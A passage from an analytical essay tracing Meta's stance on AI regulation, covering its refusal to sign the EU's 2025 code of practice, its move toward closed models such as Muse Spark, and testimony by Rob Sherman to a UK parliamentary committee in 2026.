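In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. On 18 July, about three weeks after Claybaugh spoke in Lillestrøm, Meta refused to sign it. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and objected that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Meta had already complained that the Commission's work on such models stifled innovation, according to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

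Meta's refusal to sign the code did not exempt it from the Act. Nor does it strictly contradict Claybaugh, who had supported documented risk assessments in general but doubted that anyone knew which risks to measure. But the refusal shows how little that general support commits the company to. OpenAI had already said it would sign, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, and Google and Anthropic later did so too. Companies with closed models may find the code easier to follow, which would support Claybaugh's point about treating open models differently, but Kaplan's quoted objections were not about openness.

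Claybaugh's claim that European policymakers had begun to regret the AI Act was premature but had some basis. Some European AI companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year delay, but the Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, in many cases until December 2027, because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The proposal left the main duties on models like Llama in place. Claybaugh had said in June that Europe did not know how to implement the law, and the Commission came to share some of that concern about the high-risk rules.

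### Closed models and the evidence to the UK Parliament

Meta has also moved away from the open releases that Claybaugh defended. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Claybaugh was therefore wise to refuse, in Geneva, to promise that every model would be open. But because Meta runs Muse Spark itself, it can see how people use the model, so it cannot ask for lighter duties on the grounds that it can't see later uses.

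Two months before that launch, Meta was still presenting openness as a safeguard. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, told a UK parliamentary inquiry on AI and human rights on 25 February 2026 that open models were "a glass box instead of a black box", because anyone could examine them. Researchers can learn a lot from published weights, and Sherman said that the UK's AI Security Institute and its foreign counterparts had used Llama to work out how to work together on testing models. But outsiders can only partly examine a model if Meta keeps its training data private, as Claybaugh said it did.

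Sherman's views on regulation were close to hers. He praised Britain for relying on existing agencies that knew their sectors, "in contrast to some other jurisdictions", and he wanted more consistency between countries. He also said that Meta had given users worldwide a tool for accessing their data, though only some countries required it, because the company thought this was the responsible thing to do. At the time of the 2024 Senate hearing, however, Meta had not given Australians the right to object to AI training that it offered Europeans.

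Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Sherman who should be responsible when a model gives someone bad legal advice or encourages a suicidal person. He described how Meta tried to prevent such answers. She asked again, and he said that he "would not feel comfortable expressing a view" on the right legal framework. He added that several parties would usually be involved, and that a court would have to consider which had been best placed to prevent the harm. Claybaugh had set out a similar principle in Geneva almost two years earlier. Meta had still not told legislators how much of the liability should fall on the company that made the model.
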